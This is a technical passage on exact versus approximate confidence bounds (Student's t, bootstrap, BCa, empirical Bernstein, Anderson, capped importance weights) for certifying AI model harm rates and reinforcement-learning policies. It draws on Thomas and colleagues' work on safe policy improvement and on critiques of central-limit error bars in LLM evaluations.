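The percentile bootstrap moves its upper bound in the right direction, because resamples of skewed data have skewed averages, but not far enough. Relative to the t bound, a full first-order correction raises the upper bound by γ(2z² + 1)/(6√n) standard errors, whereas the percentile bootstrap raises it by γ(z² − 1)/(6√n). Hesterberg puts this at about a third of the full correction for a two-sided 95% interval, and it is about 27% for a one-sided 95% bound.

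Two other methods make the full correction. The skewness-adjusted t bound estimates γ from the sample and adds the missing amount. The bootstrap-t computes T for each resample, using that resample's own standard deviation, and replaces the textbook t quantile with a quantile of these T values. The error of both methods shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n. In Hesterberg's simulations with exponential data, the bootstrap-t needed 101 observations to reach the accuracy described above, the skewness-adjusted t 220, the percentile bootstrap 2,383 and ordinary Student's t 4,815.

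In small samples, the percentile bootstrap also gives too narrow a bound because it makes no allowance for error in the estimated standard deviation. On exponential data, it was less accurate than Student's t up to a sample size of about 34. Hesterberg remarks that people get this backward by using the bootstrap for small samples and classical methods for large ones. With yes-or-no labels, rounding to whole harms can also outweigh the partial correction, as in the chatbot example, where the bootstrap passed a model just over the limit more often than Student's t did.

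None of these corrections helps when the sample contains no harms, because the skewness estimate and the value of T in every resample are then zero divided by zero. A method that estimates the upper tail from the sample needs at least one observation from that tail.

### What the Berry–Esseen theorem adds

The Edgeworth formula is an approximation, and it doesn't put a limit on its own error. The Berry–Esseen theorem does provide a limit for the central limit theorem. For independent observations from one distribution, the cumulative probabilities of the standardized average differ from the normal ones by at most

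C · E|X − μ|³ / (σ³√n),

where C is a constant below 0.48. This holds at every sample size, so in principle a company could add the possible error to δ and have a guarantee.

In practice the guarantee is weak. With a harm rate of 5% and 1,000 prompts, the theorem allows a difference of 6.3 percentage points, so a nominal 5% error could be as high as 11.3%. With a harm rate of 0.15%, it allows a difference of 39 points. These figures assume that σ is known, and the constants available for the studentized mean are larger. The company would also need to know the third moment in the formula, which depends on the rare harms that may be missing from its data.

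This last difficulty can be avoided when the observations are bounded. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) describes a method that Romano and Wolf published in 2000 for observations between 0 and 1. They construct a band around the sample's distribution that contains the true distribution with high probability, then apply a Berry–Esseen bound using the worst variance that any distribution in the band could have. The resulting intervals are valid at every sample size and become efficient as the sample grows, but the method requires a known range.

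### Why an exact upper bound needs a limit on the largest harm

No formula can remove that dependence. Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that a confidence interval for the mean is useless if it must be valid for every distribution with a finite mean. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses their theorem to explain why inference without assumptions about the distribution makes sense only for bounded outcomes.

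1. Suppose U is an upper bound with coverage of at least 1 − δ for every distribution with a finite mean. Take any such distribution P, for example that of a model that is always harmless, and any number y, however large.
2. Make a second distribution Q. With probability 1 − ε it draws from P, and with probability ε it gives an enormous harm M. For any ε above zero, some M makes the mean of Q equal to y.
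3. A sample of n observations from Q contains no draw of M with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. In that case it is indistinguishable from a sample from P.
4. U must be at least y in a fraction 1 − δ of samples from Q. In samples from P, it must therefore be at least y with probability 1 − δ − [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] or more. As ε approaches zero, this approaches 1 − δ.

Since y was arbitrary, U must be infinite with probability at least 1 − δ, even for the harmless model. Student's t always returns a finite bound, so at every sample size it fails with probability far above δ for some distributions.

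*Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) avoids the theorem in the usual way, by requiring all observations to lie in a known finite interval. For harm, the upper end of that interval is the important one. A known limit on the variance would also be enough mathematically, but the safety data can't confirm one, for the same reason that they can't rule out M. Yes-or-no labels have a maximum of 1 by definition, but financial losses and injuries have no natural maximum. A company can cap its scores, but its guarantee then applies only to the average of the capped scores.

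By contrast, a lower bound on the mean μ of a quantity that is never negative needs no limit on the quantity's largest value. By Markov's inequality, the sample average exceeds μ/δ with probability at most δ, so δ times the sample average is a valid but very loose lower bound on μ, with confidence at least 1 − δ at any sample size.

Even with a known maximum, the zero-harm failure can recur in a sample that looks large if a harm is severe and rare. Suppose the company scores harmful answers as 1 and catastrophic ones as 100, and limits the average score to 0.05. A model that is harmless except for one catastrophic answer in 1,000 has an average of 0.10, twice the limit. But 37% of samples of 1,000 contain no catastrophic answer, and the test with Student's t returns the model on all of them. The empirical Bernstein bound on those samples is 0.86, because its range term is proportional to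 the maximum of 100.

### Whether training favors models with hidden harms

The risk depends both on the chance that a given unsafe model passes the safety test and on which models the candidate search sends to that test. The search favors models that it predicts will pass, and its predictions tend to be too optimistic. Thomas and colleagues described this overfitting in 2015 for estimated performance but did not test it for rare harms, so the extension to rare harms below is an inference.

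Suppose the search is choosing between two models, both with an average harm score of 0.10 against the limit of 0.05. Of Model A's answers, 10% score 1 and the rest score 0. Of Model B's, 0.1% score 100 and the rest score 0. The company has 250 prompts as candidate data and 1,000 as safety data. Model A's harms are practically certain to appear among the 250, so the search will predict failure. Model B has a 78% chance of showing no harm there, in which case a t-based prediction gives it an upper bound of zero, the lowest possible, and the search would submit it. The t-test on the safety data would then return B 37% of the time, but would almost never return A.

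If this is right, a search based on Student's t removes the unsafe models for which a t-test is reliable and keeps those for which it is unreliable. Doubling the margin in the prediction, as the UMass tutorial recommends, would make no difference, because the margin for the models it keeps is already zero.

Clean candidate data are also some evidence that a model is safe, so the search should favor truly safer models too. But this evidence is weak for rare harms. A model that gives one catastrophic answer in 10,000 would have clean candidate data 98% of the time, not much more often than B, at 78%. The size of the effect in practice depends on whether training produces models like B at all, which only an experiment could establish, but an exact bound keeps its guarantee either way.

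### The dispute over central-limit intervals in language-model evaluation

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object, because of the same weaknesses, to the common practice of basing error bars for language-model benchmarks on the central limit theorem, as the Wald interval does. They accept the practice for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but many newer benchmarks are small because expert labels are expensive. One of their examples, a set of 510 labeled contracts, cost an estimated $2 million. The AIME mathematics competition has 15 problems, and LiveBench averaged 55 questions per task. Large benchmarks often consist of distinct subtasks, which Bowyer et al. say require separate treatment.

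They tested the intervals on simulated data, for which they knew the model's true accuracy. They drew 100 accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1 and, for each one, generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in all. They then counted how often each interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% central-limit interval contained it 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals with 10,000 resamples also fell short. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior did well even in small samples, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

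If the true rate is 1% and there are 100 questions, 37% of samples contain no event, so the central-limit interval covers the true rate only about 63% of the time. Average coverage over all accuracies is higher because few of the simulated models had rates as close to 0 or 1 as this.

Questions often come in clusters, such as several about one passage of text. Bowyer and colleagues found that a standard adjustment for clustering, which Miller recommended for language-model evaluations in 2024, did not restore coverage in small samples. Only a Bayesian model of the clusters did. They also found that Student's t had better coverage than the normal interval for the difference in accuracy between two independently tested models, but in the smallest samples its intervals were wider than 1, which makes them useless for comparing accuracies.

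The authors accept the objection that central-limit methods are usually adequate when their assumptions hold, but reply that nobody can easily tell in advance whether a sample is large enough, and that the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse in large samples. They decline to name a sample size at which the central limit theorem becomes reliable. They also address the objection that Bayesian intervals depend on the prior, using simulations in which the true accuracies did not follow their uniform prior. Their intervals were sometimes too wide, but coverage generally did not fall below that of the central-limit intervals.

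Later comparisons support the criticism and differ mainly on which method to use instead. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated evaluations with 15 to 100 items and recommends the Wilson interval for the average of yes-or-no data. Bootstrap intervals were overconfident nearly everywhere, and Arawjo strongly advises against them below 100 items. For two models tested on the same questions, Arawjo found that an older method by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage and produced fewer false claims of a difference than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method.

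*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports more favorable results for Clopper–Pearson. In its simulations, the normal interval's coverage was consistently below 95%, while Clopper–Pearson's was almost always above it, with intervals that were wider by an amount the article describes as modest. Wilson coverage was usually within 2.5 percentage points of 95%, but fell to 89% in one extreme case with 11 observations.

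A safety test needs a one-sided bound with the right coverage for the particular model being tested, whereas error bars can reasonably aim for coverage that is right on average. By the safety test's standard, the recommended replacements are still approximate. With a 5% limit on the harm rate, a one-sided Wilson bound returns a model after 52 harmless answers, but a model just over the limit would produce such a sample 6.9% of the time. The Bayesian upper bound with a uniform prior is much closer. For k harms in n answers, it equals the Clopper–Pearson bound for k harms in n + 1, so it returns a model after 58 harmless answers, with a false-pass rate of 5.1%. Clopper–Pearson needs 59 harmless answers and keeps the false-pass rate below 5%.

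## Mountain car in 2015: exact bounds when the possible range is enormous

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A hospital or a website may not want to try a new policy on real people before it knows that the policy performs at least as well as the current one, so it often has to estimate the new policy's performance from data that an older policy produced. This is called off-policy evaluation. Most of the observations it produces are tiny and a few are very large, as in the zero-harm cases where Student's t failed. The largest possible observation can be in the billions even though the true mean lies between 0 and 1.

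Here the undesirable behavior is performing worse than the current policy, so g is the current policy's performance minus the new policy's. If the current policy's performance is known, the new policy passes when a lower bound on its performance is at least that high.

### Importance weighting in a two-step example

Suppose a website shows each visitor one of two advertisements, A or B, on each of two visits. The old policy shows B with probability 0.2 on each visit, and the new policy shows it with probability 0.8. Each visitor's pair of visits is called a trajectory and earns a return, which is a score between 0 and 1. The returns in the table below are invented.

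The company has data only from the old policy, which rarely shows B twice. To correct for this, it multiplies each return by an importance weight, which is the trajectory's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Each A contributes a factor of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each B a factor of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

| Advertisements | Probability, old policy | Probability, new policy | Weight | Return | Weighted return |
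|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A both times | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.0625 | 0.2 | 0.0125 |
| One of each | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B both times | 0.04 | 0.64 | 16 | 0.6 | 9.6 |

Under the old policy, the mean weighted return is 0.64 × 0.0125 + 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 9.6 = 0.552. The new policy's mean return is 0.04 × 0.2 + 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.64 × 0.6, which is also 0.552. The two always agree as long as the old policy has some chance of taking every action the new one might take, because the old policy's probability in the weight's denominator cancels the probability of observing the trajectory. The company also doesn't need to know how visitors respond to advertisements, because those probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel too.

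The average is therefore right in the long run, but a typical observation is far too low. In 64% of trajectories the weighted return is 0.0125, about a fortieth of the mean. A sample of 10 trajectories has a 66% chance of containing no visitor who saw B twice, and its average then can't exceed 0.5. The rare samples with several such visitors have averages that are much too high, which offsets the low ones.

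The weights multiply from step to step, so longer trajectories make the problem far worse. With 20 visits instead of two, the largest weight is 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. The old policy produces the sequence with that weight about once in 10¹⁴ trajectories.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas's doctoral dissertation (2015), reports an example in which an agent moved around a small simulated grid for up to 100 steps, choosing among four directions at random. Thomas used 500,000 of its trajectories to evaluate a better policy. The average weighted return was 0.900, which matched the true performance to three decimal places. About 70% of the weighted returns were close to zero, and the largest was 68.3, although the calculated maximum was about 9 × 10⁵⁹.

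That maximum assumes the worst ratio of probabilities at every step, but Thomas explains that analyzing the problem more carefully may not reduce it much. A nearly optimal policy could go to one rewarding square and choose "down" about 96 times in a row. The random policy could, in principle, do the same, and the weight would then include a factor of about 4⁹⁶.

### Four lower bounds on the same data

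Mountain car is a standard test problem in which a car at the bottom of a valley has too little power to drive straight up the hill in front of it. It must first reverse up the slope behind it to gain speed. In their 2015 article on off-policy evaluation, Thomas and colleagues used a simplified version with 20 steps. They generated 100,000 trajectories with a mediocre policy and used them to evaluate a second policy, made by adjusting the first in a direction that improves performance.

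The average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest observed was about 316. To calculate the largest possible weighted return, the researchers searched for the situation and action with the highest ratio of probabilities and assumed that it occurred at all 20 steps. This gave about 10^9.4, or 2.5 billion, which a ratio of slightly under 3 per step is enough to produce. They then computed four exact lower bounds with 95% confidence.

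| Method | Lower bound on performance | How large values affect the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 | Possible maximum divided by √n |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 | Possible maximum divided by n, plus a variance term |
| Anderson | 0.055 | Discards a small share of the largest observations |
| Truncated empirical Bernstein | 0.154 | Chosen cap divided by n, plus a variance term |

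With n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin is 0.0039 times the range. The range term of the empirical Bernstein margin is 45 times smaller, at 0.000086 times the range, but the range is so large that both lower bounds are negative. The company already knew that performance can't be negative, so both bounds are useless. Even the crude lower bound from Markov's inequality, δ times the sample average, would have been better, at 0.0096.

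The two negative figures don't quite fit the stated maximum. Both imply a range of about 1.5 billion, or 10^9.2, whereas 10^9.4 would give about −9.7 million and −216,000. The discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison. Even with the smaller range and the same average, a lower bound above zero would require at least 68 billion trajectories with the empirical Bernstein inequality and about 9 × 10¹⁹ with Hoeffding's.

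### How Anderson's bound uses the whole sample

T. W. Anderson's 1969 inequality doesn't depend on the largest possible value, because it first bounds the whole distribution and then uses that to bound the mean. The distribution is described by F(x), the probability that an observation is at most x.

1. For a quantity that is never negative, the mean is the area between F and 1: μ = ∫ (1 − F(x)) dx, integrated from 0 upward.
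2. F is unknown, but the sample gives an estimate F̂(x), the share of observations at or below x. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with a constant that Massart found in 1990, F̂ is within ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of F at every x simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. The mean is smallest if F is as high as this band allows. Replacing F with F̂ + ε, or with 1 where that is smaller, gives the lower bound.

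If z₁ ≤ z₂ ≤ … ≤ zₙ are the sorted observations and z₀ = 0, the result is

μ ≥ zₙ − Σ (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ) · min{1, i/n + ε}, summing over i from 0 to n − 1.

This is the same as setting the largest observations, a share ε of the sample, to zero and averaging the result. For the mountain-car data, ε is 0.0043, so the bound sets about 429 of the 100,000 weighted returns to zero. The average falls from 0.191 to 0.055, so 0.43% of the trajectories supplied 71% of the estimate.

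Anderson's lower bound depends on neither the largest possible value nor the largest observed, although Thomas and colleagues describe the bound as depending on the largest observed. The formula discards the top observations, so the result would still be 0.055 if the largest had been 316 million instead of 316.

The bound requires all the observations to have the same distribution, so the company can't combine trajectories from several old policies. It also tends to be looser than the empirical Bernstein bound for data without a long tail, because the band has the same width even where it has little effect on the mean.

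### Capping the weighted returns

The fourth bound, the article's own contribution, replaces every weighted return Xᵢ above a cap c with c, giving Yᵢ = min(Xᵢ, c). Because Yᵢ is never larger than Xᵢ, the mean of Y can't exceed the mean of X, so any lower bound on the mean of Y is also a lower bound on the mean of X. In the advertising example, a cap of 5 changes 9.6 to 5 and lowers the mean from 0.552 to 0.368.

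The capped values lie between 0 and c, so Maurer and Pontil's inequality with range c gives

μ ≥ Ȳ − √( 2V̂ ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where Ȳ and V̂ are the average and sample variance of the capped values. The cap has taken the place of the possible maximum. The best cap for the mountain-car data was around 100, for which the range term is about 0.009 instead of 129,703. The rest of the gap between 0.191 and 0.154 comes mostly from the variance term and from what the cap removes.

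The full theorem allows a different cap for each observation, which is useful when trajectories come from several old policies with different ranges. It also holds if the old policy never takes some action that the new policy might take. In that case, the mean of the weighted returns is too low because the data omit whatever that action would have earned, so the lower bound is still valid but looser.

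Lowering the cap shrinks the range term but also lowers the mean of the capped values. Thomas and colleagues set aside one twentieth of the trajectories to choose the cap. For each possible cap, they computed the mean and variance of the capped values in this subset and put them into the formula with the sample size of the remaining trajectories. They chose the cap with the highest predicted bound, then computed the bound itself on the remaining trajectories. A poor choice of cap makes the bound loose but doesn't invalidate it.

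They couldn't choose the cap on the same data as the bound, just as a company can't choose its model on the safety data, because picking the highest of many bounds favors the ones that are too high. Thomas explains that the proof would also fail, because Maurer and Pontil's inequality requires independent values, and the capped values are no longer independent if the cap depends on the whole sample.

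A 2013 method by Bottou and colleagues has this defect. It takes the fifth-largest weight in the sample as its threshold, sets larger weights to zero and uses the threshold as the range. The resulting bound is only approximate, yet it was looser than the exact capped bound in Thomas's grid experiments, perhaps because the method discards the large weights completely or doesn't optimize the threshold.

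A company could use all its data for the bound by listing ten caps in advance and giving each an error level of δ/10. This would replace ln(2/δ) with ln(20/δ), widening the range term by 62% and the variance term by 27%. Setting aside a twentieth of the data to choose the cap widens them by only about 5% and 3%. The dissertation sets aside a fifth, on the argument that this wastes at most 20% of the data, and describes the scheme for choosing the cap as ad hoc.

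Thomas repeated the comparison on the grid problem, a longer version of mountain car, and a marketing simulation. The capped bound was the tightest exact bound in almost every case. Anderson's was sometimes tighter with few trajectories, but then both were too loose to be of much use. The exact bounds exceeded the true performance in almost none of his 100 repetitions, although δ allowed this in 5% of them, so they were still much more conservative than necessary.

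### Why a cap doesn't work directly for a cost

Safety tests usually need an upper bound on harm, but a cap lowers the estimate of harm, which can make an unsafe policy appear safe. Suppose the scores in the advertising example are costs instead of returns, and the limit on the average cost is 0.5. The new policy's true average is 0.552, so the test should reject it. With a cap of 5, the average weighted cost is only 0.368. As the data grew, an upper bound on the capped average would approach 0.368, and the test would accept the policy nearly every time.

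If the cost C lies between 0 and 1, the company can instead treat 1 − C as a reward. It weights and caps this reward, then computes a lower bound L, so 1 − L is an upper bound on the average cost. In the example, the rewards are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, and the weighted rewards are 0.05, 0.5 and 6.4, with a mean of 0.448. A cap of 5 lowers the mean to 0.392, so the upper bound on cost approaches 0.608 and the policy correctly fails. For the mountain-car result, if the cost is one minus the return, the estimated cost is 0.809 and the upper bound is 0.846.

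The subtraction must come before the weighting, as Thomas recommends. If the company weights the cost first and then subtracts it from the possible maximum, most of the values lie close to that maximum, and a cap low enough to shrink the range would also remove most of the mean.

When harm is rare, this method can need far more data than bounding the weighted cost directly. If the new policy never does harm, 1 − C is always 1, and the weighted reward is simply the weight. To show that the harm rate is below 5%, the company has to show that the mean of the weights, which is 1, is at least 0.95. With the weights in the advertising example, the empirical Bernstein inequality needs about 33,500 trajectories, assuming the sample average and variance equal their true values. Applying the inequality directly to the weighted cost, with the known maximum of 16, takes only about 2,760, because every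 observation is zero. Without any weighting, 174 harmless answers were enough. Converting the cost to a reward is therefore worthwhile only if the possible maximum is so large that the direct bound is useless, as it was for mountain car.

### Digital marketing

Thomas and colleagues also tested the capped bound on an advertising problem of interest to Adobe. They trained a simulator on data from the website of a Fortune 50 company with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. At each of 20 steps, a policy used 31 features of the visitor to choose between two classes of advertisement, and each click earned a reward of 1. In simulations of a million trajectories per policy, the old policy averaged about 0.0765 clicks per trajectory and the new one about 0.086, an improvement of 12%.

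With 2 million trajectories from the old policy, the 95% lower bound on the new policy's performance was 0.077. This was just enough to certify an improvement, but the researchers thought that such a small guaranteed gain might not justify changing policies. Another 3 million trajectories from the old policy raised the bound to 0.0803. They then ran the new policy for a million trajectories, and the bound on all 6 million was 0.081. (The article prints 0.81, evidently a misprint, since the true value was about 0.086.) Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22, even with up to 20 million trajectories.

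Each of the three bounds holds with 95% confidence on its own, so a company that plans to act on whichever is favorable should divide δ by three, as it would when testing three models.

Thomas's dissertation reports a certification for a different company that needed much less data. It took 100,000 trajectories of at most 10 steps each. The capped bound on the click rate was 0.447%, compared with 0.432% for the old policy, and the new policy's true rate was about 0.496%. The shorter trajectories may be one reason less data was enough, because they limit how large the weights can get. Thomas also used a refined form of weighting that multiplies each click only by the probability ratios up to that point, ignoring later choices that couldn't have affected it. The old data came from two policies, 90% from the company's usual one and 10% from one that chose at random, so Anderson's bound wouldn't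 have been valid.

### Self-normalized weights

Another way to control large weights is to divide by their sum instead of by the number of observations. The self-normalized estimate is

ΣWᵢRᵢ / ΣWᵢ,

where Wᵢ is a weight and Rᵢ the return or reward. If the returns lie between 0 and 1, so does the estimate, however large the weights are. Suppose 10 visitors in the advertising example include six who saw A twice, three who saw one of each and one who saw B twice. The ordinary weighted average is 1.12, which is impossible for a score that never exceeds 1. The self-normalized estimate is 0.58, close to the true 0.552.

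The drawback is bias. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels, so the formula returns the old policy's score whatever the new policy is. This bias disappears as the sample grows. However, the estimate is not an average of independent terms, so the standard inequalities for averages don't apply.

Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, derived an exact lower bound for this estimate in problems with a single decision per observation. If v̂ is the estimate and x = ln(2/δ), their bound on the new policy's value is

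B(v̂ − ε) − √( x / (2n) ),

with negative values of v̂ − ε or of the whole expression replaced by zero. The allowance ε measures how much the estimate could change if individual weights were drawn again. The factor B, at most 1, corrects for bias and gets smaller as the two policies differ more. The last term allows for chance in which situations the data contain. Neither a cap nor the largest possible weight appears in the formula. The company calculates ε and B by simulation, repeatedly drawing new actions from the old policy for the situations in its records, so it must know that policy's probabilities for every action. The theorem requires δ to be at most about 0.27, which is no obstacle in practice.

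The bound also assumes that in every situation exactly one action earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. This is true of classification, where one label is correct, but not of a chatbot that could give many acceptable answers. The original theorem did not include this condition. Kuzborskij and colleagues added it after finding an error in their proof, which used an inequality that may not apply because the rewards depend on the weights through the chosen actions. Whether the disputed step is true without the condition remains an open problem. Their experiments already met the condition, and the corrected value of B was only slightly lower, for example 0.958 instead of 0.988 for one policy with 5,000 observations.

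They tested coverage on simulated data with 10,000 observations. Because the policies differed, these were worth only about 655 observations from the new policy. The bound was below the true value in all 100 repetitions at every error level they tried, so it was still conservative. For δ up to 0.1, it was considerably tighter than the other exact bounds in the comparison, which included a bound that smooths large weights by adding a constant to the denominator, but not the capped bound from 2015. An approximate bound by Karampatziakis and colleagues was very close to the true value on average, but it exceeded the true value more often than allowed when δ was small.

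The researchers then used each method to choose among three policies, one of which was nearly ideal. On simulated data, they found the best policy in every trial when they used the new bound, for an average reward of 1.00, while the approximate bound led to averages between 0.82 and 0.88. On eight real classification data sets, the average reward was 0.90 or 0.91 with the new bound and 0.21 to 0.71 with the approximate bound. The bound with smoothed weights did about as well as the new one on five of the eight. On two data sets, every exact bound was uninformative at δ = 0.01, and the researchers had to raise δ to 0.05 to get usable results.

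The theorem doesn't cover mountain car, where each trajectory contains a sequence of decisions. Kuzborskij and colleagues think extending it to such problems is promising but difficult. They say their argument should in principle give an upper bound, which a test on harm could use directly, but they derived only the lower bound.

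## Policy improvement with exact, t and bootstrap tests

In the mountain-car comparison, the researchers chose the new policy themselves and only evaluated it. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, published the same year by Thomas and colleagues, describes an algorithm that searches for a better policy and then runs a safety test on it. The test can use the exact bound on capped weighted returns, Student's t, or a refined bootstrap called BCa, without changes to the rest of the algorithm. Each method computes a lower bound on the new policy's performance, and the policy passes if that bound is at or above a limit set by the user, usually the old policy's performance.

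### One algorithm with three tests

The algorithm uses a fifth of the trajectories as candidate data and keeps the rest as safety data. For each candidate policy, it predicts the lower bound that the safety test will produce. Among the policies predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest estimated performance. If it predicts that none will pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted bound. Switching the test therefore also changes the search, because fewer policies are predicted to pass under a looser bound.

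With few trajectories, the search overfits the candidate data, so Thomas and colleagues wrote a second version that limits how far the candidate can move from the old policy. It considers only mixtures that follow a new policy with weight α and the old one with weight 1 − α. If α is 0.5 and the old policy takes some action 40% of the time, the mixture takes it between 20% and 70% of the time. The algorithm chooses α by cross-validation. It divides the candidate data into up to 20 parts, learns from all but one, and checks the result on the remaining part.

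### How BCa adjusts the bootstrap

For a 95% lower bound, the percentile bootstrap sorts the resampled averages and takes the 5th percentile. The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap sorts the same averages but takes a different percentile, which depends on how skewed the data are. The example here uses 20 observations with a mean of 100, a standard deviation of 70.7 and a skewness of 1.41. Its figures are original calculations.

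1. Resampling. Draw 2,000 resamples and sort their averages, as for the percentile bootstrap.
2. Bias correction. Find the share of these averages that lie below the average of the original data, and convert it to a normal quantile, z₀ = Φ⁻¹(share). A share of one half gives z₀ = 0. In the example, a few large observations pull some averages far up, so slightly more than half, about 52.1%, lie below the original average, and z₀ is 0.053.
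3. Acceleration. Leave out each observation in turn and average the others. If yᵢ is the average without observation i, and ȳ is the mean of all the yᵢ, then

   a = Σ(ȳ − yᵢ)³ / ( 6 [Σ(ȳ − yᵢ)²]^(3/2) ).

   For an average, this equals the sample skewness divided by 6√n, which is also 0.053 here. It allows for the way the standard error grows with the mean in skewed data.
4. Adjusted quantile. With z as the 1 − δ normal quantile, compute

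   z_L = z₀ − (z − z₀) / (1 + a(z − z₀)).

   The lower bound is the resampled average at the percentile Φ(z_L), interpolating between two neighbors if necessary.

If z₀ and a are both zero, z_L is −z and the bound is the ordinary 5th percentile. In the example, z_L is −1.42, which corresponds to the 7.8th percentile. BCa takes roughly the 157th smallest average instead of the 100th, which raises the lower bound to about 79. Student's t gives a lower bound of 73.

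The correction also raises an upper bound on the same data, from the 95th percentile to about the 97.2nd. BCa thus tightens a lower bound on right-skewed data and loosens an upper bound. Like the other skewness corrections, it fails when the sample contains no harms.

### Error rates on gamma-distributed data

Thomas and colleagues checked the three bounds on simulated data from a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 50, which has the mean, standard deviation and skewness used in the example. They chose it because, like weighted returns, it has a long upper tail. They computed 95% lower bounds from samples of 20 to 2,000 observations, with 100,000 trials, and counted how often each bound was above the true mean.

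The exact bound was never wrong more than 5% of the time. The t bound's error rate was well below 5% in small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew. The BCa bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5% at every sample size.

The exact bound avoided errors by being very low. With 20 observations, even the best cap would typically give a bound of at most about 14, although the true mean is 100. With 2,000 observations, the bound would be about 94, compared with 97 for Student's t.

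These are lower bounds on right-skewed data, for which Student's t errs on the safe side, whereas a test on harm needs an upper bound. The first-order skewness formula given earlier predicts the error rate on each side:

| Sample size | Lower t bound too high | Upper t bound too low |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5% | 8.5% |
| 200 | 3.9% | 6.1% |
| 2,000 | 4.7% | 5.3% |

The simulation therefore supports using Student's t to show that a reward is high enough, but not to show that a harm is low enough.

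The gamma distribution is also less skewed than the weighted returns it stands in for. In the two-visit advertising example, the weighted returns have a skewness of 4.6, more than three times as high, and the weights in longer problems are far more extreme. At that skewness and a sample size of 20, the formula gives a negative error rate for the lower bound, so it is no longer a usable approximation. BCa's good results on gamma data don't show that it would be equally accurate on weighted returns this skewed. Thomas and colleagues warn that the error rates of both approximate bounds can exceed δ for some distributions. They defend BCa partly on the grounds that medical researchers routinely use it in high-risk work.

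### How much data each test needed

In the control experiments, δ was 0.05 and the limit was an estimate of the old policy's performance. On mountain car, the algorithm with the exact test never changed the policy with 50 trajectories but found improvements with 900. Student's t needed less data than the exact test, and BCa needed the least. With 5,000 trajectories, all three tests led to an optimal policy.

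Using cross-validation to limit how far the candidate moved cut the exact test's data requirement by more than half, to 400 trajectories, without changing the bound. The earlier mountain-car evaluation used 100,000 trajectories, and its best exact bound was still a fifth below the estimate. The improvement algorithm probably needed far fewer because it could search for a policy with a large gain, which is easier to certify than a small one.

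Thomas and colleagues then ran the algorithm repeatedly. In each round, it collected new trajectories with the best policy that had passed so far, added them to the data and searched again. Repetition can help because better policies produce data that are more informative about still better ones. With BCa, the algorithm could guarantee an improvement after as few as 50 trajectories. On mountain car with 200 trajectories, the repeated version with either approximate test averaged between 0.7 and 0.86 on a performance scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.6 when the algorithm ran once.

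The other two problems were a 4 × 4 grid, where an agent has to reach the opposite corner, and an advertising simulation based on data from a Fortune 20 company. The results are plotted as curves that extend to 1,400 trajectories for the grid and 3,000 for advertising. The exact test again needed the most data, followed by Student's t and then BCa.

### What so few errors can show

In the grid and advertising problems, the algorithm never returned a policy worse than the limit. On mountain car, it returned one less than 0.6% of the time with every test, although δ allowed 5%. For several reasons, these results are weaker support for the approximate tests than they appear.

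Thomas and colleagues averaged their curves over 100 runs for the grid, 100 for mountain car and 10 for advertising. If the true error rate were 5% per run, 10 independent runs would all be free of errors 60% of the time. A hundred runs without an error are stronger evidence, because they give a 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 3% on the error rate. The mountain-car error rate probably counts tests rather than runs, since a single bad run in 100 would already make it 1%. They don't specify which, and tests within a run share data, so they aren't independent.

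A second possible reason is that few candidates were bad. The starting policies left plenty of room for improvement. The researchers chose the one for the grid to be decent but improvable, and the mountain car experiment ended with an optimal policy. If 98% of candidates were real improvements, a test that passed everything would have an error rate of 2%. The article doesn't report how many candidates were unsafe.

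The repeated version also weakens the exact test's guarantee. It keeps the old safety data when it changes the policy, even though those data influenced which policy collects new trajectories, and so which candidates it will consider later. The algorithm with the exact bound is therefore strictly safe only until the first policy change. Thomas and colleagues describe a version that discards the safety data after each change, but they recommend keeping the data because they expect how conservative the exact bound is to far outweigh the effect of this dependence.

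Even without reuse, δ applies to each round separately. Over k rounds, the chance of at least one bad policy can be as high as kδ. (The article prints 2δ, evidently a misprint.) Mountain car used 50 trajectories per round, so a run of 900 trajectories has 18 tests, and the guarantee would allow an error in 90% of runs. The observed rate was much lower, which is reassuring about these problems, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a rate that low.

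### "Semi-safe" algorithms and changing environments

Thomas and colleagues called an algorithm semi-safe if it would be safe except for "a false but reasonable assumption". The term covers the versions that use Student's t and BCa, and is the forerunner of "quasi-Seldonian". Their argument for accepting such algorithms doesn't depend on how accurate the approximation is.

Every test they considered, including the exact one, assumes that the environment stays the same between collecting the data and using the policy. They note that this is often false, and that companies commonly retrain advertising policies every day because users' behavior changes. If a designer already accepts that assumption, assuming that an average is roughly normal may be minor by comparison.

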